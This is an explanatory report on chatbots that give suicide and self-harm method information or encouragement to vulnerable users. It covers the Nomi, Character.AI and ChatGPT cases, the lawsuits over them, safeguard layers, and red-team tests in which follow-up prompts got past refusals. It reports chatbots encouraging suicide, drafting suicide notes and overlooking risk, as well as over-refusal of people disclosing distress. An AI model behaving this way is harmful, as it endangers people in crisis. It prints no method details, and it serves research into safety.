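# Chatbots that supply suicide and self-harm methods to vulnerable users

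## What the failure is and how chatbots are meant to prevent it

Readers in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom, or find a local crisis line elsewhere through the Find A Helpline directory.

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Almost all chatbots now use a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text and that its developer then trains further to behave in particular ways. Some users tell chatbots that they want to die. Most developers train their chatbots to withhold method information, which is information that would help someone carry out suicide or self-harm. This training and the other protections around it sometimes fail.

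### Three failures

News reports often conflate three kinds of failure. A chatbot may supply method information, such as a usable answer to a user who asks how to end their life. It may encourage suicide, for example by agreeing with a user who writes that their family would be better off without them. Or it may fail to recognise or respond to risk, for example by listing charities when a user who has described weeks of hopelessness asks for help giving away their possessions.

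OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the maker of ChatGPT sets out how its models should behave, covers all three. The October 2025 version forbids a model to "encourage or enable" self-harm. It also requires a supportive, safety-minded reply when context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the user has stated no intent.

A single conversation can contain all of these failures. For example, a user mentions feeling like a burden and gets a breezy reply about self-care. Forty messages later, the user asks for method information and the chatbot supplies it. When the user wavers, the chatbot, which has agreed with everything so far, agrees with the plan too. Real complaints often involve more than one failure. A person testing the chatbot Nomi in early 2025 received both encouragement and method information. The family of the teenager Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT "guided" his suicide,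 as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* words it, and "guided" could cover any of the three failures.

The distinction matters because fixing one failure may not fix another. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025, had instructed ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, when she disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included the 988 crisis line. Her mother, who has the chat log of nearly 1,800 pages, says the chatbot never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide. It twice refused to write Rottenberg's suicide note, but wrote it the third time she asked.

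A chatbot can also fail a vulnerable user by refusing to engage. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models about 3,200 social-media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One small model, Phi-4-mini, declined to engage with between 21% and 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, while most of the others hardly ever declined. Yet on the posts from Reddit, the share of replies with at least one risky feature ranged from 18% to 64% across the models, and the most common such feature was inattention to what the person had disclosed. An LLM judge (a language model that labels other models' replies as safe or harmful) scored the replies, and most of the eight models are small, so the percentages are a poor guide to the leading chatbots. The results still show that a model can rarely refuse and yet overlook what a person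 has disclosed.

Even clinicians do not fully agree on what a good reply is. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that when OpenAI had experts rate its models' answers in mental health conversations, the experts agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Supplying method information is the easiest of the three failures to identify, which may be one reason it gets so much of the attention.

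### Why access to method information matters

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide without a specific plan, while suicidal planning includes a means or a time. Information about methods can help move a person from ideation to planning, and how much that matters depends on how settled the person's wish to die is. *Suicide and Youth*, a 2018 review of risk factors, says that people thinking about suicide are usually ambivalent and that the step from thought to act is often impulsive, especially among the young. If that is right, delay can save lives. *Overview evidence on interventions for population suicide* explains that without a means at hand, a person has more time to reconsider and other people have time to intervene.

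Most of the evidence concerns physical access. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) gathered 20 systematic reviews, covering 179 studies from 32 countries, and concluded that several ways of limiting access to means are effective. One review, which they rated high in quality, pooled 14 studies of one kind of physical restriction and found that the deaths the restriction targeted fell by about 91%. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a systematic review from 2013, found no evidence that the restrictions it examined led people to turn to something else. However, Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of their 20 reviews critically low in quality, and the same few studies recur across the reviews.

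A chatbot supplies information, so the argument must also explain how information raises risk. Suicide researchers do this with the concept of cognitive availability, which is how accessible a method is in a person's mind. *The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008* credits the concept to Florentine and Crane, who argued that the media increase cognitive availability when they distribute technical information. A large online survey, *Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour*, suggests that cognitive availability matters most while people are thinking about suicide, and that physical access becomes especially important at the time of an attempt. The methods people had considered were often not the ones they went on to use, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a chatbot's answer leads directly to an act.

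The closest thing to a trial of withholding information comes from Vienna, where guidelines introduced in 1987 barred newspapers from reporting suicide methods. *Suicide epidemics* reports that one type of suicide fell by 80% over the next six months, and that a later time-series analysis supported the connection. But the amount of coverage changed as well as its content, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing details alone. The case for keeping method information out of chatbots' answers therefore rests on fairly strong evidence about physical access and weaker evidence about information, none of it from chatbots.

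A chatbot differs from a search engine in ways that answer a common objection to refusals, which is that they withhold nothing because ordinary search turns up the same material. Search returns pages written for a general audience, which the reader has to find, compare and judge. A chatbot can fit its answer to one person's circumstances, settle a doubt in its next message, and keep the exchange going when the person might otherwise have stopped, all of which can remove the delay that seems to protect people. OpenAI accepts a version of the objection elsewhere in the *Model Spec*, where it lets a model translate or summarise sensitive text that the user has pasted in, because someone who already has the content gains little from the transformation. That permission doesn't extend to filling in missing parts or correcting dangerous instructions.

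I think that reply is plausible, but it rests on reasoning, because the research on access to means does not measure how much more risk a tailored answer carries than a search result. A program that keeps talking also has more chances to steer someone towards help.

### The layers of protection

A safeguard is anything built in to prevent harmful replies, such as the model's training, separate filters and human review. OpenAI, for example, described its safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

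The first safeguard is **trained refusal**. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. This training makes that behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and OpenAI concedes that the effect can weaken as a conversation grows longer (safeguard degradation). Models can also refuse to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Goel and colleagues calculated a "refusal direction", the average difference in models' internal activity between harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide. This direction helped predict which disclosures of suicidal thoughts the models would refuse, which suggests that they may process such disclosures like dangerous requests. Removing the direction from two models reduced refusals but did not reliably make the replies safer. A response protocol written with clinicians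 reduced both refusals and risk.

A **safe completion** withholds the dangerous part of a request and answers the rest. If someone asks why people in crisis hide their plans and how they carry them out, the chatbot would answer only the first question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to do this. Older refusal training depended on judging the user's intent, while the newer method scores the model's answer. Unsafe answers lose reward in proportion to their severity. Helpful answers gain reward, including those that help indirectly by pointing to a safer alternative. In OpenAI's tests, the method improved safety on requests that could have harmless or harmful uses, and made the remaining failures less severe.

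Chatbots can struggle to decide what is dangerous because the same practical question may be harmless from one person and alarming from another who spoke of despair an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses this problem. The warning signs may even be in a separate chat.

**Classifiers** are separate programs that score messages for risk and can trigger a block or a warning. OpenAI uses them to block replies that break the model's safety training, with stricter settings for minors and for people who have not logged in. OpenAI says some content has still got through, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity" of what it scores. A more sensitive setting catches more risky messages but also flags more harmless ones. Because risky messages are rare, the false flags can far outnumber the correct ones. OpenAI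 estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent. If a hypothetical classifier caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages, it would catch 495 and flag 9,995 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct.

**Crisis resources** are hotline numbers and other directions to human help. ChatGPT refers users to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory elsewhere. A 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that Anthropic's chatbot Claude also provides crisis resources when users signal suicidal ideation. Hotline numbers help only if the user calls them. ChatGPT recommended 988 to Rottenberg, but NPR could not establish whether she made contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins,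 told NPR that a person with intent needs a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes work with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on more nuanced replies about self-harm.

**Human review** is the last layer of protection, and for self-harm it has been the most limited. In August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations about harming others to a review team, which could refer them to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Reviewers matter because automated systems can flag a conversation without capturing intent or nuance, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges.

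OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature the company added in May 2026 for adults at risk. The user names an adult in advance, who must accept the role. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour, and may send the contact a short notice without the transcript. An hour is a long time if the user is acting on impulse. The feature also does not help people who never set it up, and ChatGPT did not mention it when an NPR producer opened a new account for *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). It also did not work in voice conversations at the time.

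These layers back each other up less than they may appear to. Reviewers mostly see what the automated system has flagged, and the classifier may miss an indirect hint for the same reason the model does. A few concerns arrive through user reports and third-party referrals, which Anthropic has procedures for handling.

### Companion and general chatbots

General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, are meant for any task, while companion chatbots, such as Nomi, Character.AI and Replika, are sold as a friend, partner or character. A companion's appeal lies in its warmth, its steady persona and a relationship that the user comes back to, but several of the safeguards require it to drop the character, disagree with the user or send them to someone else.

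Companies did not build general chatbots for mental health support and do not market them as health care, but people use them that way. NPR cites a survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Common Sense Media concluded that these chatbots cannot reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer users for help.

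General chatbots can also encourage attachment. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that their business model is to keep people engaged as long as possible. OpenAI denies that holding attention is its goal, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT. Users can also give a general chatbot a persona themselves, as Rottenberg did by creating "Harry" with a prompt shared on Reddit.

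### How many people are at risk

In its October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The post gives no total number of users. The Decoder applied the share to roughly 800 million weekly users:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

In August 2026, NPR applied the same share to 900 million users and got 1.35 million, which assumes that the share had not changed as the user base grew.

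Both figures are rough. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect, that its system accepts some false positives to find more real cases, and that the estimate may change materially as its methods improve. The 0.15% excludes people who show only ideation, for whom OpenAI published a share of messages but not of users. Adding up the weekly totals over a year could count the same person many times. The totals also include people who expressed risk regardless of how the chatbot answered, so they don't measure how many received method information.

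## Real cases and the lawsuits over them

Three cases have shaped the public argument about chatbots and suicide. In one, a journalist published a living user's screenshots. In the other two, parents sued over the conversations their sons had with chatbots before dying.

### Nomi

Guo (2025), in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, an article for MIT Technology Review, reported on Al Nowatzki, a man who tests chatbots and was not suicidal. He had spent five months talking to "Erin", an AI girlfriend on the companion chatbot Nomi. According to Futurism, Nowatzki had told Erin in a role-play that she and a second bot were in a love triangle with him and that the second bot had killed her. Erin kept talking to him from the "afterlife" and began encouraging him to kill himself and join her. The bot then gave him explicit information about methods, and he later received unsolicited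 follow-up messages on the same subject.

The screenshots show the chatbot both encouraging Nowatzki and giving him information about methods. He set up the scene himself, which partly explains the encouragement, since a companion chatbot is meant to stay in character and this character was dead. It explains much less about the method information, which is just as usable outside the story. The follow-up messages are even harder to attribute to his steering, because none of his messages prompted them.

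Nomi's developer replied that "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". According to Fast Feed's *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, a summary of Guo's article, the company also said the bot had a "prosocial motivation" and cared about the user. The word "censorship" implies that a filter would suppress the bot's own views. But the developer already decides how a companion behaves, including how warm it is and how firmly it holds to a role, and making it refuse to give method information would be another such decision. Companies have also argued in court that a chatbot's replies are speech.

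Nobody was hurt, so the case is not evidence either way on whether such replies lead to deaths. It is still unusually good evidence of what a chatbot will produce, because the user is alive to explain the context and neither he nor the journalist was suing anyone.

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after long use of the companion chatbot Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in a federal court in Florida. Both founders had worked on chatbots at Google, which later rehired them. Garcia's lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful death suit of its kind against an AI company.

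Garcia's reported allegations concern encouragement and a failure to respond to risk, although people often cite the case as one in which a chatbot explained how to die. LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) describes a claim that the chatbot encouraged her son to harm himself, and that the company had few if any means of protecting him or of alerting an adult to what he was writing. Garcia also said that the product misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist. A filter that blocked only method information might have changed nothing in these conversations.

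Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. The ruling did not establish what had happened to Setzer, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

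The case did not reach trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, adds that the agreement covered Character.AI, both its founders and Google, and that the defendants settled four other cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, calls the agreement one "in principle". By then Character.AI had also restricted what minors could do on its service. The settlement spared the family a trial, but it also meant that no jury weighed the chat logs and no expert testified about them under oath.

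### Adam Raine

The third case centres on method information. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC, set out their account in the *First Amended Complaint*, which quotes from Adam's chat history. Everything in the next three paragraphs is their allegation unless marked otherwise.

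Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 to study geometry, chemistry, history, Spanish and the rules for his driving test. Late that autumn he wrote that he was lonely and felt no happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings, but did not suggest that he see a professional. He later disclosed suicidal thoughts. By January 2025 ChatGPT was giving him information about methods, and by March the information was detailed. It continued the conversation after he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts. It discouraged him from letting his family discover his intentions, offered to draft a suicide note, and gave him feedback on his preparations on the last night. On this account, all three failures occurred and built on one another.

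The family's lawyers also cite figures from the conversations. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often. OpenAI's classifiers flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on the service. The system never stopped a conversation, though Edelson PC points out that ChatGPT would readily refuse a request for the text of a copyrighted book.

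The Raines attribute this omission to commercial pressure. They allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to the day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also allege that it loosened its rules on self-harm conversations to keep users engaged. The family's lawyers say they will prove that the company rushed the product to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

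The 1,275 mentions do not show how often ChatGPT supplied method information, because a reply urging Adam to call a crisis line would normally contain the word too. The flags are more informative, mainly for their trend rather than any single score. Slightly more than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, and acting on every such score would mean many false alarms. According to the complaint, Adam and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day at the peak. A full week at that pace is about 4,500 messages, so 20 flags would be less than half a percent of them. A reviewer might reasonably have hesitated over one flagged message, but would have had much less reason to after seeing the number of flags grow roughly tenfold in four months for a user recorded as 16. The last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although the conversation around it left little doubt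 about what it meant. This suggests that the classifier judged the photograph without its context.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy and told the court that the full chat history "shows that his death, while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to the filing, he had told the chatbot that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it, and that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him, who ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI had even blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use by talking to ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to talk.

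OpenAI's first point does not contradict the family's main allegation. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and supply method information in a later one, and OpenAI has conceded that this can happen in long conversations. If both sides' figures are right, Adam received both the referrals and the method information. The referrals are evidence that ChatGPT detected the risk, but that may not help the company much, because ChatGPT could have become stricter on any of the more than 100 occasions when it did so.

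The other two points concern Adam's history, and outsiders can't yet check them. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats and that the company gave the transcripts to the court under seal. An update that December says that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public. Until more of the transcripts are public, readers have to rely on the family's excerpts and OpenAI's description of the rest.

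### The coordinated cases in California

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, and their plaintiffs asked for a single judge to handle them together with the Raines' suit. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which Judge Stephen Murphy signed on 3 February, granted the request and added four later cases, bringing the total to twelve. They are grouped as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in one of the later suits, opposed it. The order paused every case until a coordination judge took over, which may help explain why the Raines objected, since their suit was already months ahead.

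Only some of the twelve lawsuits concern method information. In five of the original eight, relatives are suing on behalf of someone who died. In the other three, the plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the main allegations across the group: that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal ideation, and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

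The legal claims are older than chatbots. The Raines bring seven:

- strict product liability for a defective design, and for failure to warn
- negligence on the same two grounds
- a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law
- wrongful death, which compensates the family for its own loss
- a survival action, which carries on the claim Adam himself would have had

Under strict liability, plaintiffs must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have to show that its maker failed to take reasonable care, as they would for negligence. Strict liability is therefore easier to prove, but it applies to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question in the litigation.

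The parties also dispute whether these suits are about speech. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law firm's survey, says that defendants tend to present a chatbot's replies as expressive content, while plaintiffs focus on the system that produced them, including its guardrails, default settings, crisis escalation procedures, and marketing. The firm treats Garcia's suit as an early test of the plaintiffs' approach. Information about suicide methods doesn't fit neatly into either description. The harm comes from text, much of which might be lawful to print in a book, but the complaint is that a product stored a child's age and his suicidal thoughts and had no safeguard to keep it from giving him that text. I find the second description closer to what went wrong, although no appellate court has decided the question. The plaintiffs' own lawyers told the Superior Court of California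 that there was little appellate authority on it.

At a hearing in San Francisco on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said that the group of about two dozen suits could soon grow to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman. Published reports mention no trial date, and Swift expects the litigation to last for years.

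Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, months after OpenAI announced changes in response to the Raine suit. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, announced their suit in October. According to The San Francisco Focal, the family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal ideation, and complied when he asked to schedule social media posts for after his death. The reported allegations again concern encouragement and missed risk, and none involves method information. If they are accurate, OpenAI's changes did not prevent either failure in at least one long exchange with a minor.

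### Suits by governments

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026, and British Columbia sued in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. Their suits, which cover many harms besides suicide, allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and coached users to harm themselves and others (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

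The eight state suits add legal pressure but not much independent evidence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states had coordinated, shared the same counsel and filed complaints with large identical passages, so the suits are closer to one investigation than to eight.

The states' legal basis differs from the families'. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states rely on consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults. A state can usually win such a claim by showing that a company misled the public about its product, without proving that the product caused any particular death. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, made this kind of argument when she accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot coaches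 people to die by suicide. States used a similar approach against Meta, and it ended in a $942 million settlement.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, introduced in August 2026, and said any rules should cover the whole industry. It did not say in its reply how often the protections fail.

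### What a case can establish

A genuine and complete chat transcript can prove that a safeguard failed, because it records what the user disclosed, what the chatbot answered and in what order. One such transcript is enough to refute a claim that the safeguard always works. Nowatzki's screenshots prove a failure by Nomi, and the excerpts in the Raine complaint may prove one by ChatGPT, depending on what the remaining transcripts add.

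No collection of cases can show how often the failure happens. A case becomes public only when someone reads the conversations, finds something alarming and has the means to pursue it. The Raines say that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched Adam's devices, so other cases have probably gone unnoticed. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend, because they have no reason to sue. To estimate a rate, researchers need a known number of attempts, which they can get by posing as users, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate has done.

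The number of deaths among users is no guide either. The plaintiffs' petition puts ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. Suppose that these people died by suicide at about the national rate, roughly 14 per 100,000 a year, and that ChatGPT had no effect on them at all:

67,700,000 × 14 / 100,000 ≈ 9,500 deaths a year.

If ChatGPT users died by suicide at the same rate as the general population, thousands of people would have used it in the period before their deaths even if it were harmless. Users' actual suicide rate may be higher or lower, since they differ from the population in age and other ways. A case like Adam Raine's is worth investigating because of the content of the conversations, since the fact that he used ChatGPT is very little reason on its own.

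Causation is harder to establish than either of these because it depends on whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had refused each time, ended the conversation, or alerted someone. His family alleges that he used what ChatGPT told him. Evidence of this would strengthen the case that the method information mattered, but he might still have found the information elsewhere. Research on access to means gives reason to think that delay saves some lives, but it describes populations, so it can't establish whether he would have been among those saved.

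OpenAI's point about earlier risk factors is relevant but does not settle the matter. Suicide rarely has a single cause. Years of suicidal thoughts make a death more likely with or without a chatbot, but they also make a person more vulnerable to a chatbot that encourages those thoughts. California juries generally decide whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which need not be the only factor. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That caution is fair, and it applies equally to OpenAI's own filings. Full transcripts, medical records and expert testimony could narrow the disagreement considerably, but a verdict would still be a judgment of probability about one person. It would not show how many other users a chatbot has moved towards or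 away from an attempt.

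## Tests with simulated users and an audit of real conversations

The failure rates that researchers get by posing as users depend heavily on which requests they chose and who judged the answers.

### Three invented teenagers

*Fake Friend*, published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in August 2025, tested ChatGPT using accounts opened for three invented 13-year-olds in the United States. One was depressed and had thoughts of suicide, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. CCDH, which campaigns for tighter regulation of online platforms, wrote 20 prompts for each child and worked through them in conversations of up to two hours. The model was GPT-4o, which Adam Raine had used.

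ChatGPT refused some prompts, but the researchers got around some of the refusals. Within 72 minutes, the depressed girl's account had received method information and drafts of suicide notes. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. OpenAI responded that it was still refining the chatbot.

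A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so CCDH also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Its researchers labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. By that standard, 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) were harmful. The rate was 44% for suicide and self-harm (176 of 400), 50% for substance abuse and 66% for eating disorders.

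Even the 44% is an upper limit for method information, because some of those 20 prompts asked for other things, such as creative writing about self-harm. CCDH's own staff assigned the labels. A second researcher checked them and a third helped settle disagreements, but CCDH describes no outside check.

The choice of prompts matters even more. Only 36 of the 60 ever produced a harmful answer through the API, so all 638 harmful answers came from the 720 that those prompts received:

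638 / 720 ≈ 89%.

Twenty-four prompts never produced a harmful answer in 20 attempts, and the rest produced one about nine times in ten on average. A different mix of these prompts would have given a very different overall rate, so 53% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT gives real teenagers harmful answers.

The app did worse than the API, giving harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts. CCDH suspects that hidden instructions in the app make the model more compliant. The app may also have done worse because a researcher entered the prompts in a single conversation and pressed on after refusals. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which audited four chatbot products, treats the API and the consumer app as distinct systems built on one model. A rate measured on one may therefore be too high or too low for the other.

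### CCDH's test of GPT-5

In October 2025 CCDH published a comparison of GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as an advance in safety. Each model received the same 120 prompts. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52, according to a Guardian report excerpted by Patient Safety Learning. GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note that GPT-4o had refused to write. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 also encouraged further conversation 99% of the time. According to Futurism, OpenAI objected that the test had used the API and predated changes the company made that October.

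The gap between the models could be due to chance. If the two were equally safe and every answer were independent, a difference of at least 11 in 120 would occur about 15% of the time. The result still counts against the claim that GPT-5 was clearly safer on these topics. The switch to safe completions, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes, may explain the gap, because a model that refuses outright less often has more chances to include something it should have left out.

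The Center for Countering Digital Hate also tested how OpenAI responds to reports of harmful answers. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported GPT-5's replies through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. The center published the results as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

### Newer models

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, reused prompts from CCDH's second study to test six general-purpose models and Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors, including the first and last, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team sent each of ten suicide and self-harm prompts to each model 100 times, then sent a follow-up meant to get around refusals. GPT-4o judged the responses using a slightly edited version of CCDH's definition of harm.

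| Model | Harmful first answers | Harmful answers after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 10% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than GPT-5, so newer versions aren't necessarily safer. Ash did best on the first answer by a wide margin, but after the follow-up its failure rate rose to 10% and no longer differed statistically significantly from Gemini 3 Flash's. With only ten prompts, one that always fails adds ten percentage points to a model's failure rate, so small gaps between models mean little.

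The rerun also gives a rough idea of how much the judging matters. Across all three topics, CCDH found 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful (63 of 120), while Stamatis and colleagues found 20%. Both used the API and prompts from the same CCDH study. Settings, repetitions or updates to the model may explain part of the difference, but a human campaigner and a language model probably also have different thresholds for calling an answer harmful.

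The same models scored close to 100% on two other published tests. One, SimpleSafetyTests, consists of clearly unsafe requests. In its section on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, all six general-purpose models answered safely every time in 2,000 runs, and Ash failed once. In the other test, a user asks openly for method information and then reframes the request over several messages. The lowest score was 98.9%, from GPT-5.2 in the suicide scenario.

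These scores are compatible with the failures on CCDH's prompts because the requests and the scoring differ. When someone states a wish to die or to be hurt, the wording itself is grounds for refusal, and developers have had years to train models for that case. Many of CCDH's prompts leave the purpose open, and a model that treats them as harmless will answer them. On the test with reframed requests, the judge marked a reply unsafe only if it gave enough information to answer the original question, whereas CCDH's definition also covers replies that make self-harm look normal or appealing. A company could therefore truthfully report near-perfect scores for a model that often fails on less explicit requests.

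### When a direct answer is harmful

Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues studied how chatbots handle requests that are neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. They wrote 30 questions about suicide and had clinicians score each one by how likely an answer was to help someone act on suicidal thoughts, Euronews (2025) reports. In October 2024 they asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 answers.

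The chatbots mostly agreed with the clinicians at the two ends of the scale. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Claude directly answered the very-low-risk questions every time, and that none of the three chatbots directly answered the very-high-risk ones. They were inconsistent between those extremes. ChatGPT directly answered questions in the second-highest risk category 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. The chatbots also did not readily answer some questions that asked for therapeutic help. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, covered four studies and found similar errors, in both directions, in the middle of the scale. In one of the studies, GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every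 veteran, regardless of urgency.

Stamatis and colleagues also repeated McBain's test. In the high-risk category, GPT-5 gave direct answers 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%, while DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Ash gave none. In the category that clinicians had rated very high risk, GPT-5.1 gave direct answers 14% of the time, and the other models were at or near zero. Almost all of GPT-5.1's direct answers in that category were to one question, which it answered directly in 81 of 100 attempts. An average over all 30 questions would have hidden this result.

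A direct answer is often the right one, though. Some of the questions are about national statistics or the effect of a law, and others are about how to support a suicidal friend. One of the five high-risk questions asks for the chatbot's opinion rather than method information, so a clear, kind "no" would count as direct. Ash directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions. It directly answered a request for online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts 25% of the time, against 74–100% for the other six models. Ash may have asked about the person's feelings first, which can be good practice, but the measure doesn't distinguish that from evasion. The paper describes directness as a behavioural profile rather than a safety measure.

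McBain's study also has limits that apply to the rerun. Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, notes that the clinicians were a small convenience sample and that each question was asked on its own. The chatbots may also have refused some questions because of particular words rather than an assessment of the risk.

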